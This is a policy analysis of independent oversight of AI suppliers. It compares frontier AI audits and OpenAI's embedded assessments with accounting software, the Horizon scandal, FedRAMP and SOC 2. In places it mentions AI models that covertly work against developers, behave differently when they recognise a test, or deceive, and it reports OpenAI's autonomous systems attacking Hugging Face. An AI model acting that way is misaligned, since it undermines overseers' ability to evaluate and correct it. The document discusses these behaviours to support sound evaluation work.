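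Burnat and Davidson predict that customers more deeply integrated with a supplier will monitor less, and that documentation can stay equally good while outcomes get worse. They suggest testing these predictions in areas such as medical devices, credit scoring and public-sector hiring, using records of customers changing suppliers and of serious incidents. A simple comparison between companies could mislead, because companies with riskier systems may also choose different contracts. Until somebody does these tests, the model makes premise 4 plausible for suppliers of the AI itself but doesn't establish how often the problem occurs.

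### What an independent audit would require

The strongest remedy in the model is an audit that the vendor can't control (Δ), though this is harder to arrange in practice than to include in a model. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditing can become proxy compliance too, since auditors and the companies they examine may both want to look rigorous.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what good audits of the leading AI developers might involve. It defines frontier AI auditing as a thorough check by outsiders who have extensive, secure access to a developer's confidential information. They establish whether what the developer says about safety and security is true, and whether its models and procedures meet the standards that apply. The proposal counts systems as "frontier" if they are no more than a year behind the best. The screening company would fall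 outside this definition, but the developer of its language model might fall within it.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

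Several of their recommendations address the problem of a supplier choosing its own test:

- Auditors should be able to set the metrics and criteria. An auditor of the CV software could then use a one-point margin even if the company preferred two.
- Auditors should disclose financial relationships, and people who move between auditing and industry should have a cooling-off period first.
- Standard terms should stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and somebody should urgently look for ways to pay auditors that don't make them dependent on the company they audit.
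- A conclusion should expire when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. A new version of a model could invalidate a report within days.
- A separate body should supervise the auditors and be able to revoke their accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" without such safeguards. They also observe that developers can currently have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

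Many of the contributors work for organisations that might carry out these audits, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test advanced AI systems, and AIUC, which runs the AIUC-1 standard. They know the practical problems well, but they also have an interest in companies buying more audits. (Contributors don't necessarily endorse every recommendation.)

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

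OpenAI has started a programme that comes closer to this proposal than ordinary outside testing does, though critics consider it far too restricted. The company argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

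The usual practice had been to test a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some severe risks arise before release, while a company is using the model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine training records, monitoring systems and decisions as well as the finished model.

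On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of several of the assessments.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
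| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

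Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about what each organization controls. Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models, review selected internal tests and a large number of past transcripts, and run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

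Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version, and Transluce can take disputes to it. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI accepted and refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

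Apollo Research has somewhat similar terms. It plans two public reports, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Such work could still make models safer, but it would be a poor substitute for an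 independent assessment.

An assessor can depend on a developer for access as well as money. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, which OpenAI controls. Even an unpaid assessor has some reason to avoid unnecessary conflict if it wants to be invited back.

### The argument over access

Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessments had very narrow scopes and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees might mention a problem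 that nobody formally recorded. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Some restrictions are reasonable, since a leaked model or training method could do real damage. Brundage and colleagues also accept confidentiality agreements and redacted public reports. Mowshowitz points out that no one was forcing OpenAI to let the assessors in.

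The disagreement sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and that discussions were continuing. Nightingale considered the access insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

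If Meinke's description is accurate, the restriction directly affects Apollo's conclusions, because Apollo set out to examine training, testing and internal use, and a model could behave well in one part of training and misbehave in another. The talks might still end with Apollo getting what it expected. Apollo's right to describe its working conditions in public has already been useful, because outsiders learned about the dispute within weeks and can take it into account when they read the eventual reports.

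In Burnat and Davidson's terms, evidence that stays under the vendor's control mostly adds to t, while independent capacity adds to Δ. OpenAI's programme has elements of both. METR is free to set priorities and the board committee receives an unredacted report, but OpenAI's control over staff, access and redactions makes the checks less independent. The findings also carry no regulatory penalty. In the mitigation equation, the penalty λF multiplies Δ, so an audit with no consequences would change nothing. Bad publicity or pressure from the board could serve as a penalty, but nobody yet knows how strongly OpenAI would respond to either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilot that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

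The assessments also focus on models during training and internal use rather than on the product that the screening company uses, so even an excellent report might not cover how a model scores a two-column CV or what OpenAI's monitoring tools show to customers. To check this independently, somebody would have to run their own layout test on the live ranking software, with a margin that neither the AI developer nor the suite vendor chose.

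## What accounting software shows

Companies have bought accounting software for decades, and much of it combines record-keeping with built-in checks, as a compliance suite does. If selling such packages gives vendors control over what counts as adequate practice, accounting should show signs of it by now. The evidence from large American companies and small British businesses is fairly reassuring. The Post Office's Horizon system is a worrying case, though it differs in important ways from a package that companies choose to buy.

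### Large companies after Sarbanes-Oxley

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting failures at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls over financial reporting, the safeguards that keep a company's accounts accurate. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report from Congress's audit office, explains the section's two parts. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess these controls each year. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to test the controls and sign an opinion on them, called an attestation. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares don't need the auditor's opinion, and neither do many young or low-revenue companies.

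Business software from firms such as SAP and Oracle keeps orders, deliveries, invoices and payments in one system, so it can enforce many controls automatically. When a company buys laptops, for example, one employee enters the order, a manager approves it and the warehouse records the delivery. When the invoice arrives, the software compares it with the order and the delivery record, and releases the payment only if all three agree.

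The software can also enforce separation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive task between several people. An employee who could both add a supplier and approve payments to it could invent a supplier and collect the money. The software therefore checks everyone's permissions against a list of forbidden combinations.

Vendors influence practice through details such as the tolerance for matching an invoice to an order. If the laptop order was for $10,000 and the invoice comes to $10,300, a 5% tolerance lets the payment through and a 2% tolerance stops it. Sarbanes-Oxley sets no tolerance, just as the EU AI Act sets no margin for CV layouts, and a busy finance department may keep whatever its software or consultant suggested. But a bad tolerance is easier to catch than a bad layout margin, because an auditor can compare the order with the invoice and see the extra $300.

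The tolerance also does not change the accounting rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent non-profit body, decides how American companies must report the laptops in their accounts. Most companies assess their controls against a framework from COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations. If a software package did not follow the accounting rules, the company would have to correct its accounts, no matter how many other companies used the same package.

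Some evidence suggests that built-in controls work. In 2011 the accounting researcher John Morris found that companies that had installed this kind of software were less likely to report weaknesses in their controls than similar companies that hadn't. But a company that can manage a huge software project may also be better at keeping its books. The comparison also can't show whether the companies had kept their vendors' default settings, which matters most for premise 3.

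Compliance costs help explain why small companies might want a package. In the Act's early years, public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. More recently, GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from section 404(b).

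Companies also spend money on the controls themselves. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with a single location averaged about $700,000 in internal costs, and those with ten or more locations averaged about $1.6 million. GAO couldn't isolate the cost of software because companies use the same systems for other work. Automation may eventually reduce costs, but auditors have to test each new system in its first year, which adds to the cost.

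The effect of this spending on accuracy is less clear. GAO examined 100 cases in which a company had to restate, or officially correct, its accounts. Among the exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of those that needed an auditor's opinion. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all companies, and exempt companies also tend to be smaller.

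Auditors can also miss a lot. In a 2023 study that GAO cites, 66% of companies that later restated their accounts had first received a favourable opinion on their controls. A favourable opinion is therefore only moderately reassuring, even in a field with public standards and independent auditors.

Public bodies have continued to decide how strict the system should be. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors, adopted a standard for auditing controls in 2004 and replaced it in 2007 with one that required fewer procedures. Congress exempted the smallest companies from these audits in 2010. In 2011, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, studied whether to ease the requirements for mid-sized companies. Claims Journal (2011) reported that they found no specific evidence that the savings would justify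 the loss of investor protection. Congress still exempted many young companies in 2012.

Practice can also become stricter while the official text stays the same. One member of a company's audit committee told GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and attributed the increase to the PCAOB's changing requirements. PCAOB officials said that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed. In GAO's account, neither the committee member nor the officials attributed the increase to a software vendor.

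### Why auditors can't design the systems they audit

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Section 201 of Sarbanes-Oxley therefore bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to a company while they audit it, including designing and implementing its financial information systems. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* rules put this into effect in 2003. In the laptop example, an auditor who had set the 5% tolerance would have an obvious reason not to criticise it.

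The ban still allows an accounting firm to design systems for companies it doesn't audit, and audited companies still pay their auditors. The ban also doesn't limit concentration. Every public company in America could buy the same software and comply with section 201, as long as none of their auditors had designed it.

The EU AI Act has a similar independence rule for the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems. But the CV-screening company may assess its own product without outside review, so it could rely on a vendor that wrote the layout test, chose the margin, ran the test and produced the report.

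### Small businesses and Making Tax Digital

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), requires many small businesses to use compatible software under a programme called Making Tax Digital. The programme began in 2019 with VAT, a sales tax. In April 2026 it extended to income tax for sole traders and landlords with more than £50,000 a year in gross income from their businesses and property. They must keep digital records, send HMRC a summary every three months and file their yearly tax return through software. The threshold will fall to £30,000 in April 2027, adding about 1,077,000 people, and to £20,000 in April 2028, according to HMRC's *Sole traders and landlords earning more than £30,000 urged to act now* (2026).

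Other companies supply the software. HMRC publishes interfaces, the technical instructions that let their products exchange data with its computers, and it keeps a list of the products it recognises.

Suppose a plumber who takes in £34,000 a year spends £60 on pipes and records the purchase under an expense category. The software adds up each category every quarter. HMRC's *Use Making Tax Digital for Income Tax* (2024) explains that the categories are the same as in the ordinary British tax return, so the vendor has little say over them. HMRC also supplies an estimate of the tax due, but ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, points out that vendors can choose whether to display it and whether to include HMRC's prompts to taxpayers. A vendor can therefore affect how likely the plumber is to notice a mistake, but not how much tax the plumber owes.

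The published interface also leaves room for specialist products. A landlord who likes spreadsheets can keep using one and add bridging software, which sends the spreadsheet's figures to HMRC. Bridging software can stay on the market alongside full accounting packages because HMRC controls the connection, and the owners of those packages can't close it. An AI testing firm has no such guarantee, since a suite's owner decides which outside results the suite accepts.

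Lowering the threshold to £20,000 will bring about 970,000 more people under the duty, according to HMRC's *Reduction of the mandation threshold from £30,000 to £20,000 from April 2028* (2026). Together they will spend £380 million on the transition and then a net £101 million a year, or about £390 each at first and £104 a year afterwards. The yearly figure allows for savings of only £3 million in total, but HMRC's method excludes wider benefits such as a clearer view of the business's finances.

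Free products reduce the cost for some people. Ross Martin's *Compare software for Making Tax Digital for Income Tax* lists a free product from Sage, a large accounting-software company. LITRG, a group that campaigns for taxpayers on low incomes, warns in *Choosing Making Tax Digital software* that some products are free only for a limited time and that people with complicated affairs may need more than one product.

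The comparison also lists products from QuickFile, TaxNav, untied and Xero, but there are no known public figures for how many customers each supplier has. One or two of them could easily have most of the market. Customers also seem to find the choice difficult. HMRC's *Research to explore the customer decision-making process of choosing compatible software* calls it a commercial decision, but reports that businesses expected more help from HMRC. ICAEW says a business will probably need one product that covers both VAT and income tax, so it may have to change supplier if its VAT software doesn't add income tax. A full package may well have an advantage, then, even though its owner has almost no say over the tax rules.

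### Horizon and the people who couldn't check it

The Post Office commissioned Horizon from a supplier that later became part of Fujitsu, began installing it in branches in 1999, and required them to use it. Because Horizon wasn't a bundle that won customers in a market, it can't show whether bundling concentrates control. But it is an example of what can happen when people who depend on a record have no practical way to challenge it.

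Horizon recorded a branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If, for example, a customer deposited £2,000 and a fault recorded the deposit twice, Horizon's figure would be £2,000 more than the branch had. Counting the cash would confirm the gap, but it would not show whether money was missing or the record was wrong. To find out, somebody would have to trace the deposit through Horizon's data or compare it with the customer's bank records.

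Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that weren't real, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025). The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted branch operators and staff in England and Wales, using Horizon's data as proof that money was missing and that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain it. It also used the data to hold operators contractually liable for shortfalls.

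The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands had faced demands for losses that never existed. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, puts the number of wrongful prosecutions of branch operators at more than 900. The inquiry has so far published only the first volume of its final report, which covers the harm and the compensation. It is still giving the people it criticises a chance to respond to the rest.

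The law made Horizon's data harder to challenge. An Act of 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document in court in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and since 2000 criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant who can show that the computer may have malfunctioned shifts the burden back to the other side. But an opinion piece in Computer Weekly argues that people without access to the system are unlikely to have evidence of a malfunction. Branch operators who couldn't see Horizon's fault records had this problem.

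The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed replacing it and then withdrew her amendment. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister wanted to address the problem through court rules instead. He also relayed the minister's account of stricter rules abroad, including a German requirement that systems meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output.

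A rejected applicant who suspects that a hiring tool marks down two-column CVs would be in a similar position to the branch operator, because the employer, the screening company and the suite vendor would have all the logs. The suite's report would not, however, be legal proof that the tool is fair.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Feature | Large US companies | Making Tax Digital | Horizon | AI compliance suites |
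|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Congress, the SEC and standards bodies | Parliament and HMRC | The Post Office, through its contracts and procedures | Lawmakers write the duty; vendors mostly choose tests and pass marks |
| Are the formats public? | For published accounts, but not for most internal records | Yes, for data sent to HMRC | No | Usually not, and hiring tools have no required format for tests or logs |
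| Can people check for errors outside the software? | Yes, with invoices, bank statements and stock counts | Yes, with invoices and bank statements | Partly, but a cash count couldn't show which side was wrong | Rarely, because no outside record contains the right score for a CV |
| Is the auditor separate? | Yes | No yearly audit for most, but HMRC can inspect | No independent check of a disputed branch balance before prosecution | Optional for hiring tools |

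The American and British cases mostly support the claim that software sellers gained power over how people carry out the rules but little over the rules themselves. SAP can suggest a tolerance, and a tax product can leave out HMRC's estimate, but neither determines what counts as profit or taxable income. This conclusion is an inference from who writes and changes the rules, since no known study measures vendors' influence on accounting standards.

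American tax filing is a partial exception. In 2002 the US tax authority promised not to offer its own free online filing service, and in return a group of software companies, including Intuit, offered free versions to some taxpayers. The promise lasted until 2019. The companies gained protection from a public competitor, which is more than the power to choose default settings, though they didn't get to decide what people owed.

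Defaults can also matter in accounting when a rule calls for judgement. A company that buys $10,000 of laptops has to spread the cost over the years it expects to use them. The yearly expense is $3,333 over three years or $2,000 over five. The accounting standard requires a reasonable estimate but doesn't give a number of years for laptops, so many companies might accept whatever their software suggests. Their position is very similar to that of the screening company with its two-point margin, and it fits Bamberger's argument about compliance software in banks. The difference is that a company can eventually check its accounting estimate. If most of the laptops stop working after three years, it will know that five was too long.

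A CV score has no equally good test. The layout test compares two scores for the same CV, much as a bookkeeper checks that the two sides of the accounts balance. Both checks catch inconsistencies, but consistent scores or accounts can still be wrong. A ranking tool that scored every applicant 50 would pass the layout test. The employer could later compare scores with job performance, but only for the people it hired, so it would learn very little about good applicants whom the software had ranked low.

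Unlike accounting, AI safety also did not have settled rules before vendors began selling software for it. American companies had official accounting standards decades before anyone sold them business software, so vendors had to build their products around those standards. AI compliance suites are already on sale, but the European accuracy standard is still unfinished.

The public interface is probably the easiest of these safeguards to copy. A regulator could publish a common format for test results and logs without first deciding how steady a CV score should be. The screening company could then take its records to another supplier, and a specialist's results could be used in any suite that supported the format. That would weaken premises 2 and 4 much more than premise 3, because a common format would not prevent lenient margins.

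## What cloud security certification shows

Cloud security resembles AI safety more closely than accounting does. Most buyers can't inspect the product, so they rely on someone else's report, and companies have found ways to make those reports cheaper. A small seller to the US government can build on a large approved cloud and count the cloud's safeguards as its own, which may help large clouds as much as small sellers. In the private market, software companies prepare the evidence for SOC 2 security reports, and many also recommend the accountants who sign them, which raises a separate worry about how independent those accountants are.

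### Federal approval before the reforms

The White House's budget office created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, in 2011 so that agencies wouldn't each have to examine the same cloud service from scratch. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program.

Suppose the CV-screening company had wanted to sell to a federal agency in 2023. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes two routes to approval. The company could have applied to a board of chief information officers from GSA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The board chose which services to consider partly by how widely agencies already used them, so it would probably not have considered one from a ten-person newcomer. The other route was to find an agency to sponsor the company.

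Once it had a sponsor, the company would write a security plan describing its controls, hire an accredited assessor to test them, and schedule repairs for any weaknesses the assessor found. The sponsoring agency would review the plan, test results and repair schedule and decide whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's office would then make a final check, after which other agencies could reuse the documents.

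Agencies reused these files. By April 2023 FedRAMP had approved 300 services, and the 24 main federal agencies had used those approvals 1,478 times, or about five times per service. The number of uses had risen 60% since July 2019. But nine agencies told the budget office that they also used cloud services without FedRAMP approval, even though the office's rules required it.

Approval was expensive. Eight providers gave GAO cost estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million, for a total of $12.4 million. The estimates didn't all cover the same things. One provider reported about $367,000 for the assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million for the assessor, staff, contractors and system upgrades. Even the lowest estimate would be a large risk for a ten-person company with no federal sales.

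Sponsoring a service also cost the agency money. The Department of Veterans Affairs put its cost at about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it had sponsored. Once one agency had paid, others could reuse much of the work for free, so each had a reason to wait for another to go first. This may partly explain why providers told GAO that sponsors were hard to find.

People had argued for years about whether this shut out small sellers. In 2020, *Reforming FedRAMP*, from the technology think tank ITIF, complained of "artificial barriers" to selling to the government. Coalfire's *Securealities* had disputed the belief that FedRAMP was only for large companies, but Coalfire sells FedRAMP assessments, so it had an interest in more companies applying.

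### What a small seller inherits

Control inheritance means that a seller counts a supplier's already approved controls toward its own compliance. The seller lists in a table which controls the supplier handles, which the seller handles and which they share.

The split of work between supplier and customer depends on what the supplier rents out. With basic infrastructure, the supplier runs the servers, storage and networks, and the customer looks after the operating system and the application. With a platform, the supplier also manages the operating system and programming tools, so the customer has less to do and inherits more from the supplier.

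The table below illustrates a typical division of the work when the screening company rents basic infrastructure. The controls and their codes come from NIST's catalogue of security controls, but each supplier publishes its own division.

| Control | Cloud supplier's part | Screening company's part |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access (PE-3) | Locks and guards the data centre | None, since it inherits the whole control |
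| Repair of flaws (SI-2) | Updates the host machines | Updates its operating system and ranking software |
| Network boundaries (SC-7) | Protects the shared network | Sets firewall rules for its own servers |
| User accounts (AC-2) | Manages its own employees' accounts | Decides who may log in, and removes people who leave |
| Developer testing (SA-11) | Tests its own services | Tests the ranking software |

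A full table has hundreds of rows. Suppose it lists 300 controls, and each costs $2,000 to put in place, document and test. A company doing everything alone would spend $600,000. If it inherited 100 controls completely, paid half the usual cost for 100 shared ones and handled the last 100 alone, it would spend $300,000.

This saving helps the screening company, but it also protects the approved cloud from unapproved competitors. Spread over three years, the saving is worth $100,000 a year. If the company's hosting bill is $60,000 a year, a cloud supplier without approval couldn't win its business even by hosting the software for free. An approved rival could still compete for it, because the company would inherit similar controls from that rival. The power a supplier gains from inheritance therefore depends heavily on how many approved clouds are available.

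Some sellers inherit almost all their security controls from another company's system. OnePlan, which makes project management software, serves federal agencies through a system run by Project Hosts. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Marketplace Lists OnePlan Within Project Hosts’ Class D System* (2026) reports that FedRAMP certified this system, GSS One Azure, and lists OnePlan's software within its boundary. This arrangement gets OnePlan into the market faster but makes it dependent on Project Hosts, which in turn builds on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

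Inheritance can also spread a mistake. In late 2024, federal reviewers examined GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. Microsoft's documentation was so poor that they doubted they could judge the product's security, according to an internal report that ProPublica obtained. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) revealed that FedRAMP approved it anyway. If a seller built on a service like this, its table would mark the doubtful controls as inherited, and an agency reading the table might assume that someone had resolved the doubts. Dudley and Burke also point out that cloud companies choose and pay their own assessors.

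Customers also sometimes neglect their own share of the security work. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems in four agencies. The agencies could show that they had reviewed the supplier's security reports for six of the systems and had collected and reviewed activity logs for five. The sample is too small to represent the whole government. Still, these agencies have security staff, and a ten-person company could even more easily assume that its approved cloud service handled all of its security.

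### FedRAMP 20x and its results so far

GSA announced a new approval process, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Under the old process, a company described each control in writing and an assessor checked it, typically once a year. Under 20x, the company's systems regularly produce measurements that software can check, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators. For example, an agency might see how many former employees' accounts were still open that morning, instead of reading the company's promise to remove them.

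The pilot also removed the need for an agency sponsor. That could matter more to a small seller than the automation, because a company that couldn't find a sponsor couldn't get certified, however good its engineering was.

FedRAMP became much faster in the same year, mostly because it handled traditional applications more quickly, not because of the new process. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) gives 49 approvals for fiscal year 2024. FedRAMP reported 144 for fiscal year 2025, when it also cleared its backlog. GSA said that the time for an approval had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. When GSA (2025) reported the first 114 of that year's approvals, only four new services had come through 20x.

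The speedup may also have been smaller for sellers than it sounds. FedRAMP (2025) reported cutting its "final review time" to under 30 days, but a company has to write its plan, fix its systems and pay its assessor before that review starts.

Results from 20x came slowly at first. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions in the summer of 2025. The office reviewed only 13 of them during the pilot, partly because demand was higher than it expected. The second pilot, which tested the more demanding "moderate" level, drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) approved the first group on 6 March 2026 and six more providers by 27 April.

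The permanent process opened in the summer of 2026 with classes from A, the entry level, to D, the strictest. FedRAMP (2026) said sellers could increase their investment as agencies' interest grew. A small company could therefore start with a cheaper certification and pay for a higher one after finding customers. In July, the Department of Veterans Affairs removed another obstacle by clarifying that a cloud seller doesn't need an existing certification to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

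By 3 November there were seven Class A certifications. Perplexity, an AI search company, had just received the first full certification in Class C, which roughly matches the old moderate level. In *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, Will (2026) also counts 12 pilot certifications in Class B and more than a dozen in Class C. Nearly 100 products were partway through the process. Nobody yet had a full Class B certification or any Class D certification under 20x.

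These numbers are encouraging for a process only a few months old, but they don't show how much federal business the new sellers are getting. FedRAMP says agencies already make wide use of the products from the pilots, but admits it lacks the data to demonstrate this. Pilot certifications have gone to a mix of companies, including Google, OpenAI and Filevine, which makes legal software. AI companies are prominent partly because the second pilot reserved places for AI products the government had prioritized.

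Compliance-software companies have also done well out of the reform. They made up the largest category of submissions in the first pilot, and the second was open to them as a "critical need" service. FedRAMP (2025) expected one of them, Paramify, to help many other companies adopt 20x. Vanta, which is best known for preparing companies for SOC 2, received a Class C certification in July 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. (This was probably a pilot certification, since Perplexity's was the first under the full rules.)

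Vendors like these may have some influence over what counts as good evidence. FedRAMP sets the indicators, but it found in the second pilot that assessors were unsure how deep and broad the testing had to be. If a popular tool tests 10% of a company's servers each night, an assessor with no clearer guidance might treat 10% as normal. That would be an example of premise 3 in a programme whose rules are public, though there is no known evidence that it has happened.

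### Does inheritance open the market or strengthen large clouds?

Letting software sellers inherit security controls from an approved cloud provider probably concentrates the market for infrastructure but widens competition in software. Ordinary software made up 955 of the 1,478 uses of FedRAMP approvals that GAO counted in 2023, while services that included basic infrastructure accounted for 255. Many of the software sellers could hardly have built and guarded their own data centres. Because they can inherit those controls, they can compete with one another and with the software that large clouds sell.

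Inherited controls have the opposite effect among infrastructure companies, where they favour clouds that are already approved. Every seller that builds on an approved cloud brings it revenue, and would have to redo part of its own approval to move to another. A new infrastructure company has to get its own approval before sellers can inherit controls from it. Large clouds would have big advantages even without FedRAMP, because data centres are expensive.

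The size of the effect is unknown. GAO's figures don't show which clouds approved products run on, and there is no known public count of how many depend on Amazon, Microsoft or Google. In November 2026, FedRAMP added a "Third-Party Resources" tab to each product's page. If sellers list their underlying clouds there, someone could make that count.

Large cloud providers also gain less control over security practice than over sales. NIST writes the catalogue of controls and FedRAMP decides which ones apply, so Amazon can't drop a requirement it dislikes. Microsoft's free security upgrades for federal agencies were a much more direct way to displace rivals.

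Inheritance would probably work less well for AI safety. A locked data centre is locked for every customer, so it makes sense to check it once. But how consistently a screening product scores a CV depends on the language model, the screening company's instructions to the model, and the code that extracts text from each CV. Even if the model's developer had tested it thoroughly, the finished product could still give two layouts of the same CV very different scores. The screening company could inherit the developer's security controls, but it would still have to run its own layout test.

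### Who does what in a SOC 2 report

According to FedRAMP, none of the companies in the first 20x pilot was interested in reusing a SOC 2 report. Private software buyers, however, often ask for these reports.

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, writes the criteria. They cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but leave many details to each company. For example, a company has to control who can get into its systems, but the criteria don't specify how quickly it must close the account of someone who leaves. The screening company might promise to do it within a day, while a competitor allows a month. Both could get favourable reports if they kept their promises, so a buyer would have to read the details to see the difference.

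The company chooses its controls and supplies the evidence. An independent certified public accountant (CPA) decides how to test the controls, then signs an attestation. One test might be to pick ten people who left the company and check when their accounts were closed. In a Type I report, the CPA gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

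### How software companies came to recommend the auditors

Companies used to submit evidence for a SOC 2 report as dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Automation platforms now collect much of it directly from a company's systems. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, acknowledges that this makes the work quicker and more efficient. The platforms also provide standard policies and lists of controls, so a small company doesn't have to write its own. If a platform's standard policy allows a week to close an account, many customers will presumably keep that deadline, much as they might keep the two-point margin.

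Most platform companies are not accounting firms, so they can't sign SOC 2 reports. They have built networks of firms that can, and they refer customers to those firms, which are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. The platforms have also spent heavily to appear at the top of search results. A company that has just lost a sale for lack of a SOC 2 report will probably find a platform before it finds an auditor.

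Referring customers to an auditor gives the platform some power over the auditor, even if nobody mentions it. Suppose a small accounting firm charges $4,000 a report and gets 200 customers a year from one platform. If it fails a customer who deserves to fail, it risks annoying a partner that brings in $800,000 a year, whereas an auditor the customer found independently risks only $4,000.

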